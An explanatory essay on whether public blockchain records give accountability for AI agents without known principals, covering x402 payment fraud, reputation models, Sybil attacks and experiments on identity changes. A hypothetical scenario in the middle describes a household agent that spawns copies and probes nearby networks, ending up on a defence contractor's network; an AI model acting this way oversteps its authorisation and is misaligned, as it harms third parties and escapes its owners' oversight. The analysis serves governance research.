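# Does observability without identity produce accountability for autonomous AI agents?

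## What accountability requires beyond a record of actions

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal with little human supervision. It plans its own steps, calls outside tools and sometimes spends and receives money. Most agents have an operator, who deploys and runs the software, and a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whom a court can hold responsible. These may be the same party. Observability is how well others can see and check what an agent did, during or after the act. Accountability means that an actor must answer to someone who can judge its conduct and impose consequences. Public ledgers, such as blockchains, are shared transaction records that anyone can read and no single party can rewrite. They provide a good deal of observability, but computer scientists, economists and lawyers disagree about whether this produces accountability when nobody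 knows the principal and a replacement agent costs almost nothing.

A simple fraud illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an agent sells data analysis and takes payment into a crypto wallet through x402, a standard launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for web requests in stablecoins. These are tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. The buyer's software requests the service, the seller's server returns a price, and the buyer signs a transfer of $300. An intermediary company, called the facilitator, submits the transfer to the blockchain. The seller should send the result once the chain confirms the transfer, but this seller sends nothing.

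*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the x402 standard puts payment before delivery, so a dishonest seller can keep the money and withhold the service. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) adds that nobody can reverse a basic x402 payment after execution, and that the standard has no hold on funds that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. Both teams are promoting their own designs and have reason to emphasize this weakness, but it follows from the order of payment and delivery.

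An operator can drop an address and open another for only a network fee, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies ERC-8004, a set of blockchain registries where agents can list an identity and collect reviews. The registries held more than 170,000 registrations by May 2026, most of them placeholders. Reviewers need no deposit or past purchase, so the operator can also give the new address a good reputation for a few cents.

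Every transfer stays public, so the buyer can see the amount, the time and both addresses, but not who controls the seller's address or whether the same person controls the new one. The ledger doesn't record the failure to deliver either, because the work takes place outside it.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats an operator's good reputation as capital that brings in future business, and fraud as a way of cashing it in. Fraud is profitable when the immediate gain exceeds the future income lost with the old reputation plus the cost of starting again. A visible record makes the reputation valuable but doesn't stop the operator from abandoning it.

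### Which parts a log supplies

The most useful definition of accountability for this case comes from the study of European government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum that calls the actor to account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". Bovens breaks this definition into seven elements, and the wallet case satisfies few of them.

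| Bovens's element | What the public ledger supplies in the wallet case |
|---|---|
| A relationship between an actor and a forum | An address without a name, and readers of whom none has charge of the case |
| An obligation on the actor | Nothing |
| Explanation and justification | Nothing |
| Conduct to be explained | The payment in full, the missing delivery not at all |
| Questions from the forum | Nothing |
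| Judgement | Evidence that a court or a later buyer could use |
| Possible consequences | A bad record, for as long as the operator keeps the address |

Bovens considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. He also agrees with those who include the possibility of sanctions in the definition of accountability, since without that possibility an actor is merely providing information.

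Bad publicity may do little to hold the wallet's operator accountable, because the operator can switch to a new address with a clean history in minutes. Bovens does allow informal forums and informal consequences, including bad publicity, so buyers who read the ledger and shun a dishonest address might count as a forum of sorts. ERC-8004 also lets anyone reply to a review, so an accused agent can explain itself, though it has no duty to. Publicity alone can affect how people behave. When the Dutch and British school inspectorates put their reports online, Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on them, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Those head teachers, however, could not escape a bad inspection history by quickly reopening their schools under new names.

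### From action to consequence

Imposing a sanction requires linking the action to an agent, the agent to a principal, and the principal to a consequence. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) treats the first two links as separate technical requirements, which a legal proceeding then joins.

A public ledger links payments to agents well, because each transfer carries a signature that only the holder of a particular cryptographic key can produce. The signature does not show which model, instructions or tools led to the transfer, and it does not cover anything the agent did elsewhere. An ERC-8004 identity can also change owners, because it is a transferable token, so the current owner may not be the party that built its record.

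The wallet case fails at the link from agent to principal. Blockchains attach assets to keys, as Li and colleagues point out, and a key needs no legal owner. Addresses also do not correspond one-to-one with parties. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) distinguishes the facilitator that broadcasts an x402 payment, the payer that signs it, and the operator, an economic entity that may control many paying wallets and receiving addresses.

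Agents that don't use a blockchain raise a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) describes a workshop where lawyers, technologists and former officials warned of a "traceability crisis". Current login and logging practices assume that an identifiable human is behind each online action, but that assumption fails when agents work across several platforms. Participants also thought that responsibility had to be shared among the builders, integrators, platforms and users who shape an agent's behaviour.

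Bovens calls the same difficulty in government the "problem of many hands", where outsiders cannot tell which official contributed what to a bad decision. One established way round it is to hold the organisation to account as a whole and let it assign blame internally. This works because a ministry or a company has legal status and a known physical address, both of which a wallet lacks.

Even a known principal may be hard to hold accountable. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the principal may live outside the court's jurisdiction, have no assets, be hard to locate, or be dead. He and colleagues add the straw principal, a real and verifiable person who is not the one actually responsible. A buyer who learned that the wallet belonged to someone on another continent would probably not find a lawsuit over 300 dollars worth bringing. Most agent payments are far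 smaller. According to Li and colleagues, x402 carried more than 100 million payments worth about 24 million dollars in its first seven months, an average of roughly 24 cents each. Since no single buyer will sue over that amount, the case for legal identity has to rest on repeated frauds and large losses.

### Degrees of identity

Between a nameless agent and a fully identified one lie several arrangements, and they have different effects on the chain.

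Anonymity prevents observers from linking actions to each other or to a person. Public blockchains do not provide anonymity by default, because every transfer shows the address it came from. A lasting pseudonym links its holder's actions to each other without revealing who the holder is, and the holder has a reason to keep it. A disposable identity is a pseudonym that its holder can easily abandon and replace, leaving any bad record behind.

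Identity escrow adds a verifiable link between the agent and a legally responsible person or organisation, which a third party holds and discloses only under set conditions. China has built a national system of this kind for agents, with the link split between two government agencies. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks and similar firms to verify their customers' identities, have a comparable effect because the firm knows the customer's name but the public does not. With public legal identity, anyone who deals with the agent can see who is legally responsible for it.

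Whether a blockchain address is a lasting pseudonym or a disposable one depends on the economics of replacing it. Gatta and colleagues stress that starting again means losing customers and spending time winning them back, as well as paying the fee for a new address. An agent with two years of real reviews and steady work may therefore keep an address that its operator could replace in seconds, while an agent with only a dozen reviews, all from wallets its operator controls, has no such reason to keep its address.

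### Why software agents strain the chain

Swindlers changed their names long before language models existed. Software makes this easier and adds some problems that have no close human counterpart.

An agent's behavior depends on its configuration, which consists of its model, instructions, tools and memory, and the operator can change any of these without changing the agent's address. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that current identifiers attach to a container, such as a wallet or a registered name, rather than to the configuration that determines what the agent does. A selling agent that earned its reviews with a strong model and careful instructions may therefore serve the next customer with a cheaper model and different instructions, under the same name and score. Conversely, the operator can run an identical configuration under a new name, without the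 old name's history.

Agents also run in parallel and disappear when the job is done. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that lets its agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent spawns seventeen copies, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The logs contain an approval from an instance that nobody claims, and the open-source agents no longer exist. Each element of this scenario already exists in some form.

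Deleting an agent especially harms the explaining stage in Bovens's scheme, because there may be nothing left to question. Investigators then have only what the operator chose to keep. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan, 2024) suggests that logs of an agent's memory and reasoning could help investigators understand why it malfunctioned. Companies that run agents for their users can keep such logs because they see the agents' inputs and outputs. Users who run agents on their own hardware have to choose to keep logs, which a fraudster will not do.

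How much this matters depends on whether someone can find the principal. A buyer who can sue a company has little need to prove which of the company's seventeen copies of an agent took the money. The problem is greater when agents of several principals act together, as in the FBI story, or when reputation is the only safeguard. Arbel and colleagues call the tie between an action and a human principal "thin" identity. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, a way of sorting agents into stable units with coherent goals, because humans cannot foresee or monitor every decision they delegate. Hu and colleagues worry about agents with no principal, such as those that other agents create or that are still running after their owners abandoned them. They expect such agents to become more common but accept that today's commercial model services have identifiable operators who can bear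 consequences.

### Deterring, compensating and stopping harm

Deterring misconduct, compensating victims, and stopping harm while it is happening each require something different, but proposals for governing agents often treat them as one aim.

Deterrence requires that the operator expect to lose more from cheating than they gain. In principle, this can work without anyone knowing the operator's name. A reputation that is hard to rebuild may be enough, and so may a stake, which is a deposit that the agent or its operator forfeits if misconduct is established.

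Compensation requires money that the victim can reach. Usually this means a defendant with assets, since damaging a seller's reputation does not repay a buyer who has lost 300 dollars. The exception is money set aside beforehand. In the design that Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose, a blockchain contract holds the payment until the seller delivers, and the buyer can take it back unaided once the hold expires. No one has to know who the seller is, but someone still has to decide whether the seller delivered, and the protocol's operator largely does this. The buyer can also recover only the sum held. If the agent had corrupted the buyer's database as well, the buyer would get back 300 dollars and bear the rest of the loss.

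Stopping harm in progress requires access and speed. Chan distinguishes real-time monitoring, which can catch a harmful action as it happens, from activity logs, which help when the harm becomes recognisable only much later. Monitoring works best when an overseer can quickly tell that something is wrong and knows what to do about it. In Bovens's terms, such intervention is control, a broader category than accountability, because blocking a transfer doesn't require anyone to explain or justify anything. Monitoring would have come too late for the first buyer in the wallet case, whose loss was complete once the payment went through, but it might have protected the next buyer.

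Hu et al. argue that unnamed agents should be watched and constrained as they act, because reputation cannot discipline them. He et al., whose team helped build the Chinese escrow system, disagree, arguing that one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant".

Neither side rejects the other's tools outright. He and colleagues treat monitoring and prevention as complements to attribution, which means tracing an action to its agent and principal. Hu and colleagues want constraints to target the operator or the protocol. The two groups disagree about the harms that constraints fail to prevent. He and colleagues argue that these harms make it necessary to be able to trace actions to a legal person. Hu and colleagues expect such tracing to fail more often as chains of delegation lengthen and some agents end up with no principal.

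## Formal models of reputation when names are disposable

Members of early online forums could shed a bad reputation by registering again under a new name. One woman, banished from an eating-disorder chat group for inventing her story, joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse and later another group, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS. Friedman and Resnick (2001) use her case in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* to introduce an economic model of how much cooperation reputation can sustain when anyone can change names for free.

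In their model, all players can see every past move under every name, and nobody can falsify or hide an entry. This record is much better than the ledger in the wallet case, which missed the failure to deliver. If cooperation breaks down in the model, the cause is therefore the disposable names, not a flawed record.

### Fixed names and free names

At the end of each round of the game, a share α of the players leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrive. A player stays for 1/α rounds on average. In each round, the players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting (cheating) whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

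| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that nobody can change names. Players follow one rule: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who obeyed the rule last round, and defect against anyone who broke it. Occasional mistakes do little damage under this rule. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. In the next round the new partner defects, and the cheater gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. The cheater is still in the game for that round with probability 1 − α, so the expected loss is 2(1 − α). Cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone, as long as 1 ≤ 2(1 − α). This holds when α is at most 1/2, which means players stay for at least two rounds on average.

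If players can change names without penalty, a cheat can defect, drop the name and return as a newcomer, with whom the rule requires everyone to cooperate. The defection is still fully recorded, but under a name nobody uses any more, so the cheat still gains 1 but now loses nothing, whatever the value of α.

In theory, collective punishment would solve this. If everyone defects forever after a single defection, a defector can't escape punishment by taking a new name, and cooperation is again an equilibrium for α up to 1/2. But a single accidental defection then ends cooperation permanently. Forgiving after a few rounds doesn't fix this in a large population, because someone defects by accident in almost every round.

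### Making newcomers pay

Cooperation can survive mistakes if newcomers owe dues, meaning that they always cooperate even though veterans in good standing sometimes defect against them. In each round, a public random signal shows everyone whether dues apply, which they do with probability *q*.

To find the *q* that deters cheating, consider a cheat who returns under a new name when dues are payable. If the cheat meets a veteran, the payoff is −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If the cheat meets another newcomer, the payoff is 1, whereas a veteran would have taken 2, so the loss is 1. In a large population with few mistakes, newcomers make up a share α of the players. The expected loss is therefore

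(1 − α) × *q* × [2(1 − α) + α] = *q*(1 − α)(2 − α).

Setting this equal to the gain of 1 gives *q* = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

The dues lower the average payoff. When a veteran defects against a cooperating newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains only 1, so their combined payoff falls by 1. In any round, a share α(1 − α) of the players are veterans facing newcomers. Multiplying by *q* gives a loss of α/(2 − α) per player, so the average payoff falls from 1 under full cooperation to 1 − α/(2 − α). If players stay for ten rounds on average, veterans defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff falls by about 5%. If players stay for only four rounds, these figures rise to 76% and 14%. The loss would be serious in a market where operators create agents for a few jobs and then delete them.

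Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better. For α below 0.3 and any given average payoff above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches that payoff once the error rate is small enough and the population is large enough for errors to keep occurring. A few malicious players have much the same effect as errors.

The proof relies on two ideas. First, in a large population, one player's misconduct barely changes how everyone treats the next round's newcomers, so veterans must routinely fare better than newcomers. Second, the most efficient way to create that difference is to have veterans take from newcomers, because the veterans then gain part of what the newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small transactions and gradually raising the sums, as a cautious buyer of agent services might do, is less efficient in this model because nobody receives what the newcomers forgo.

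Traders in real markets had developed versions of dues on their own. Sellers on eBay waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, and people who traded playing cards online expected the partner without a reputation to send first. Economists have since tested the model's predictions in the laboratory.

The theorem gives some support to pseudonymity, since with long-lived players, reputation under freely replaceable names achieves most of what it would under fixed names. But the gain from cheating in this game is always 1, however good the player's reputation, and deterring veterans from cheating places a burden on honest newcomers.

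### Paying for a name, or getting only one

Dues can also be paid in money. Suppose every new name requires a fee, and the existing players share the proceeds. Newcomers can then enjoy full cooperation from their first round, a returning cheat has to pay again, and nothing is wasted, because the fee only moves money between players. But sharing the proceeds gives players a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and those who expect a short stay won't recover what they paid.

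If the system keeps the fees instead, a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can exclude poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. To deter a rich cheat, the fee must be at least 111, which is the gain of 1 from cheating divided by 0.01 and by the 0.9 chance of still being in the game. The whole game is worth only 10 to a poor player, who will stay out rather than pay. Players could post a bond that they forfeit for misconduct, but unlike a fee, a bond requires an authority to decide who has misbehaved.

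Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary issues each person at most one such pseudonym per "arena", such as all the auctions on one site. Players treat holders of these pseudonyms as they would treat players in the fixed-name game, and defect against anyone who uses an ordinary name. Nobody then wants an ordinary name, and full cooperation returns without fees or dues, even when players differ in wealth.

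The intermediary doesn't need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. The applicant creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, disguises the public one by multiplying it by a random number, and signs the request with a key tied to their real identity. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the disguised key and sends it back. The intermediary's signature is still valid after the applicant removes the disguise. The intermediary could still guess who owns a new pseudonym if it appears just after a request, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

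Deterrence in this game therefore requires that each participant have only one name, which is a weaker condition than knowing who the participant is. Somebody still has to verify real identities when issuing the pseudonyms, and a person could get several by borrowing friends' identities. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the operator, since an operator who had used up one agent's pseudonym could create another agent. The only sanction is a bad reputation within the arena. A wider arena makes that sanction more severe, but it also links activities that people have good reason to keep separate, such as Friedman and Resnick's example of a person who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

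### Many names at once

Free names also let one party hold many at once. The operator in the wallet case could review its own service from a dozen addresses. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether members of a computer network can tell that two names belong to different parties when no authority vouches for anyone.

The setting favours the defenders. Every message arrives, and nobody can forge a signature. But members know one another only through messages, so the only direct proof that two names are two parties is a task that one party could not manage alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. Douceur proves four limits on this approach:

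- An attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass for a thousand members.
- If the tests are not simultaneous, an attacker can reuse the same resources for one name after another, without limit.
- If a certain number of accepted names can vouch for a new one, attackers who control that many names can bring in as many fakes as they like.
- If honest members don't coordinate the timing of their tests, even the weakest attacker can have separate groups of them vouch for several fake names.

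A defence without a central authority would need members with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole network, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. They are no more realistic for AI agents, whose operators can rent computing power by the hour.

A central registrar isn't subject to these limits because it can refuse a second name to the same party. Douceur doesn't explain how the registrar would recognise that party. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this takes a manual or in-person check in practice, and the registrar must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Some systems depend on a registrar implicitly. For example, a network that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and Douceur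 warned that an apparently unrelated change in allocation could remove the protection.

A market might tolerate fake names if they could not improve anyone's score. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) prove that no symmetric reputation function on a static graph is proof against Sybil attacks, in which a participant uses fake names to raise its score. A static graph is a fixed network whose links represent past dealings or ratings. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if the scores stay the same when participants swap labels, so a participant's score depends only on its position in the network.

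A reputation rule that ignores labels fails because an attacker can create a fake copy of the entire network, with a fake account for every participant and a fake link for every link. The rule has to give the copy of the best-rated seller the same score as the original. It can keep the attacker from gaining this way only by giving everyone the same score, which would not help buyers choose between sellers. *MeritRank* (2022) lists PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, among the global scores that attackers can manipulate with fake accounts.

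The solution is to treat identities unequally. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows through the network are Sybil-proof. For example, a buyer could count only the trust that reaches a seller through parties the buyer already deals with. A network of fake identities then earns no trust, because no path leads to it from the buyer. The guarantee is limited, however. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) argue in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that reputation mechanisms need to meet stricter requirements to withstand the most profitable attacks. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that another family of defences assumes that few links connect honest participants to fakes. That is a strong assumption in a market where a one-cent payment creates a link.

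*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the unequal approach to agents that pay through x402. Most of the team works at Circle, which issues the stablecoin used in most x402 payments. Their system rates an unfamiliar seller by tracing payments from the buyer to sellers it already uses, then to those sellers' other customers, and then to the unfamiliar seller. Fake customers can join this chain only by spending money at the sellers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars there can give a fake seller a rating of at most *m*, however many names the attacker creates.

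In a simulation with 813 real buyers, an attacker had to spend $8,259 to put a fake seller at the top of every buyer's list, about 20% of what those buyers had spent. Under a common alternative, which counts how many customers two sellers share, the same attack cost $358. But an attacker who targeted only the biggest buyer needed $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The system also imposes a form of dues on newcomers, since a new seller has no rating until a customer of one of the buyer's existing sellers tries it.

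### Cashing in a real reputation

The bound that Ramji and colleagues prove assumes that the fake seller has never had an honest customer. It doesn't cover an agent that works well for months, attracts real buyers and then takes their money. Gatta and colleagues model this kind of agent.

In this model, an agent's reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is the average score, and the maturity measures how much recent evidence supports that score. Buyers give the agent more business as either number rises, and each matters more when the other is high, so a perfect score from three customers brings in little work. In every period the agent either works honestly or cheats once. An honest agent earns a fee on the volume of business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its future score. A cheating agent takes a larger share of that volume but forfeits any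 stake, pays a reset cost and continues with a damaged reputation or a new name.

Leaving aside the costs of quality and of locking up a stake, cheating is unprofitable when

gain from cheating ≤ (honest future − value of a restart) + reset cost + stake + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty).

The final term is an addition to their model, which has no principal for a court to punish. This term lets us compare identification with the other measures.

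Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator can gain 100 by cheating. Continuing honestly under its current name is worth 120, starting again under a new name is worth 90, and switching names costs 5. An operator that cheats and then switches names therefore loses 120 − 90 + 5 = 35, which is 65 less than it gains. Each of the following measures would close that gap.

| Measure | Change that adds 65 | What it costs honest operators |
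|---|---|---|
| Distrust of newcomers | A restart is worth 25 instead of 90 | Newcomers start with much less business |
| A charge for new names | A reset costs 70 instead of 5 | Newcomers pay 65 more to enter |
| Stake | The operator forfeits 65 | They lock up 65 while they work |
| Traceable principal | A 10% chance of a penalty of 650 | They must identify themselves to someone |

A public log affects the difference between the honest future and the restart. If buyers could see no history, an old name would be worth no more than a new one, and cheating would cost only the 5 for the reset, so the log accounts for the other 30. However detailed the log becomes, the expected penalty stays at zero as long as nobody can connect the name to a principal. The stake also stays at zero unless someone demanded a deposit beforehand, although the log may provide the evidence for confiscating it.

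Sybil attacks reduce the 30 that the log supplies. If cheap fake reviews raise the value of a restart from 90 to 115, a cheater loses only 10 and the shortfall grows to 90. The stake of 65 in the table is enough only if the operator is certain to lose it, and if half of all frauds go unproven, the stake has to be 130. The table's 10% chance has to be the combined chance of finding the principal, winning the case and collecting the money, and the threat is weaker against a principal who doesn't have 650.

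These sums are fixed, whereas in the model of Gatta and colleagues both the gain from cheating and the value of future honest work grow with the agent's reputation. In the limit where reputation doesn't change with each job, which they can solve exactly, an agent without a stake is more tempted to cheat as its reputation rises if the share of business a cheat can take exceeds the discounted total of honest fees over all periods. In their baseline figures, a cheat takes 70% of the volume and honest work earns 6%. If each period's income counts for 90% as much as the previous period's, the fees add up to 60% of the volume, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If it counts for 95%, they add up to 120%, and a better reputation strengthens the motive to stay honest. An agent whose temptation is rising may still be far from cheating, but buyers who entrust it with larger sums because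 of its good record may be giving it a reason to cheat them.

Gatta and colleagues also compare a cheat who has to start again under a new name with one who keeps the old name with a lower score. Having to start again generally deters better, because the cheat loses the record's maturity as well as the score. A marketplace that lets a well-established account survive a fraud with a few bad reviews therefore weakens deterrence. The model imposes one outcome or the other, while a real operator could choose whichever was worth more. It also leaves out fake reviews and assumes that cheating damages the agent's reputation, so it probably overstates how effective reputation would be in an open market.

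Stakes reduce what a cheat can keep, but they also tie up money that an honest agent could use elsewhere. When that money could earn a high return, a larger stake can increase the busiest agents' temptation to cheat. In the exactly solvable case, this increase is never large enough to make an honest agent cheat, provided that locking up the money costs less than the honest fee.

A larger stake also lowers the quality of honest work, because it makes each unit of future business less profitable and so gives the agent less reason to invest in the reputation that attracts that business. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise setting the stake at the lowest level that still prevents fraud. Agents with high scores also put in less effort, since they have little left to gain, while agents with mature records put in more.

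## Experiments with people who can change their names

In Friedman and Resnick's model, others treat newcomers so poorly at first that nobody gains by cheating and starting again under a new name, so in equilibrium nobody changes names. Real buyers may trust newcomers more than the model's buyers do, and real sellers may be more honest or less calculating. Wibral's *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (2014) tested this in laboratory markets with 288 students.

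### A market with erasable ratings

Half the students were buyers and half were sellers, and they kept these roles for up to 20 rounds, changing partners every round. Buyers and sellers each started a round with 10 points. The buyer could send any part of this to the seller, the experimenter tripled it, and the seller sent back as much or as little as they liked. If the buyer sent all 10 points and got 15 back, both were better off, but the seller could keep all 30.

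Wibral ran three versions with 96 students each. In the first, buyers who sent points to a seller then rated that seller good, neutral or bad, and later buyers saw the seller's totals and latest rating. The second version also let sellers erase their profile for free at the start of any round and appear as a "new player". The third had no ratings. Some students joined partway through, so a buyer in the second version could not tell a real newcomer from a seller who had erased a bad record.

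| | Fixed profile | Erasable profile | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount buyers sent, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return on what they sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyers' earnings per round | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Sellers' earnings per round | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

When profiles could be erased, sellers kept everything after 15.3% of investments, compared with 8.8% when profiles were fixed, and buyers sent nothing nearly twice as often. Buyers bore the whole loss, since sellers earned about the same in both markets. If each session counts as one observation, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 9% of the time for the amounts sent and 6% for the returns. A regression that uses every round gives stronger evidence for the difference in returns.

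Even so, the ratings seem to have helped. Buyers earned more than twice the return they got without ratings, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker and the difference in the amounts they sent could easily be due to chance. Results also varied widely. In one session with erasable profiles, buyers earned 81%, as much as in the best session with fixed profiles, but in another they lost 6%.

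Sellers erased their profiles in 28% of the rounds in which they could, mostly to escape bad ratings. 63% of erasures came when a seller had exactly one more bad rating than good ones, and 86% of sellers in that position erased. Sellers fell roughly into two groups, those who changed identity at most once and treated buyers well, and those who changed often and returned little. Some sellers also seem to have built up a good profile and then exploited it, because when an identity lasted several rounds, buyers tended to profit at first and take a loss in its final round.

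About 90% of the sellers who appeared new were old sellers who had erased their profiles. Buyers lost 10% on average when dealing with these sellers but made 40% from real newcomers. Buyers partly anticipated this and sent new sellers 4.88 points, compared with 7.38 when profiles were fixed. Honest newcomers therefore paid dues, but the dues were too low to deter cheating. A seller with one more bad rating than good ones received only 3.29 points, so such a seller could still gain by erasing the profile. When profiles could be erased, sellers with mostly bad ratings earned 20.74 points per round and those with mostly good ratings earned 18.39. With fixed profiles, the two groups earned about the same.

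Wibral ran a second game to test whether the earlier result depended on ratings, which record buyers' opinions and not what sellers did. In this game, sellers either shipped the goods or didn't, and buyers saw that history. Sellers still shipped only 69% of orders when they could erase their history, compared with 88% when they could not. Buyers bought from new sellers 52% of the time when histories could be erased, compared with 96% when they could not.

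### A small charge for hiding

Most real systems impose some cost on erasure, and *Endogenous Reputation Formation* (Kamei, 2015) tested a small one. Players in groups of four met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 25 points each, two defectors got 10 each, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got 5. After every round the game had a 95% chance of continuing, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. Each player played five games with different people.

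Every player had an identification number. In some versions, players could hide it before a round, which made them anonymous to their partner and kept their choice off the record. Hiding was free in some of these versions, while in others the player lost 2 points each time. Kamei also varied whether the partner alone or the whole group saw the record of a player who showed the number. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

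| | Number always shown | Free to hide | 2 points to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the partner sees the record | 61.6% | 29.7% | 67.0% |
| The whole group sees the record | 76.0% | 57.4% | 72.9% |

Without any numbers, players cooperated 33.4% of the time. So when hiding was free, a record that only the partner saw lost its benefit, but one visible to the whole group kept much of it. This is some evidence for observability, since a wider audience helped even when players could avoid being recorded.

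Players hid 30% to 40% of the time when hiding was free, but only about 3% of the time when they had to pay 2 points. With the charge, cooperation returned to roughly the level it had reached when nobody could hide. Even after paying, a hidden player who cheated a cooperator got 28 points, 3 more than for cooperating. Kamei suggests that the charge worked partly because paying to hide makes a player look especially suspicious. If the partner responds by defecting too, the hidden player gets 8 points, compared with 10 for defecting openly.

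That signal is missing when someone opens a new account, because a partner cannot tell that the newcomer has played before. The charge was also large relative to the stakes, at 40% of the 5 points that a player gained by cheating a cooperator. In contrast, the network fee for a new wallet address is a tiny fraction of a 300-dollar fraud. Kamei's players also had to take part, so the experiment does not measure how many honest people a charge would drive away.

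### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea went much further than a small charge and required large websites to verify the identity of everyone who posted. The requirement followed a series of celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments. According to APC, an international network of digital rights groups, the system started at 37 major sites in June 2007. It later covered all sites with more than 100,000 daily users.

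Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, explain that Korea's real-name rule let users post under a pseudonym once they had given the site their name, national identification number, address and phone number. The site kept a record linking each pseudonym to its user. This arrangement resembles identity escrow more than public naming, so it tests whether people behave better when the authorities can trace them.

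The measured benefits were small or disputed. Poynter (2012) reported that a study by the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. But Poynter also reported that researchers who compared comments on two websites from 2005 to 2010 found a significant reduction in uninhibited behaviour.

Cho and Kwon studied comments from the election campaign of April 2012, when the rule was still in force but the regulator had already announced its repeal and many sites had stopped checking. Among 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites, 18.1% of those on the sites that still verified users contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on the other sites. Verification may not have caused the difference, because only five sites still verified users, they weren't assigned to do so at random, and they may have attracted angrier readers. People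 who wrote ten or more comments produced almost half of the comments on those sites but only a fifth on the others. The gap in rudeness remained when Cho and Kwon compared commenters who wrote similar amounts, which makes a large benefit from verification unlikely, at least in that campaign.

Comments posted through a social media account, which usually displayed a profile that other readers could visit, contained less abuse (10.7%) than other comments (17.0%). People chose whether to use such an account, and milder people may have been more willing to. But the pattern suggests that commenters cared more about what their peers could see than about what the police could find out.

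Storing so many identities also exposed them to theft. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of some 50 million people. Korean sites had collected such details before the rule, but the rule required the largest sites to keep them for anyone who wanted to comment.

On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reported that all eight judges agreed, on the ground that fear of punishment discouraged people from voicing dissent. The court later upheld identity checks for message boards run by public bodies, in *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (Constitutional Court of Korea, 2022).

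### Three sets of rules at the Huffington Post

The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its rules for commenters twice within a year. Until December 2013, anyone could open an account under any name, and people moderators blocked quickly returned. The site then required new users to verify their accounts through Facebook, though they could still comment under a pseudonym. In June 2014, it moved the comments to Facebook's commenting system, which showed each user's Facebook name and picture.

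For *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2020), Moore, Fredheim and colleagues collected 45 million comments from before and after these changes and scored them for "cognitive complexity". This index is built from counts of long words and of words such as "because" and "perhaps", and it tends to rise when people give reasons for their views. It was highest in the middle period, when commenters used lasting pseudonyms. Moore wrote in The Conversation that it fell under Facebook names but stayed above its original level.

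A site's average can improve because its worst users leave. Moore and colleagues therefore looked separately at 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, and found that their scores rose by 0.24 points. This effect is modest, a little smaller than the 0.32-point gap between government and opposition speakers in Swiss parliamentary debates. The people who stayed also swore less. Many others did leave, and *Anonymity and Online Commenting* (Moore, Naughton and Fredheim, 2015) reports that the number of comments fell sharply after the first change.

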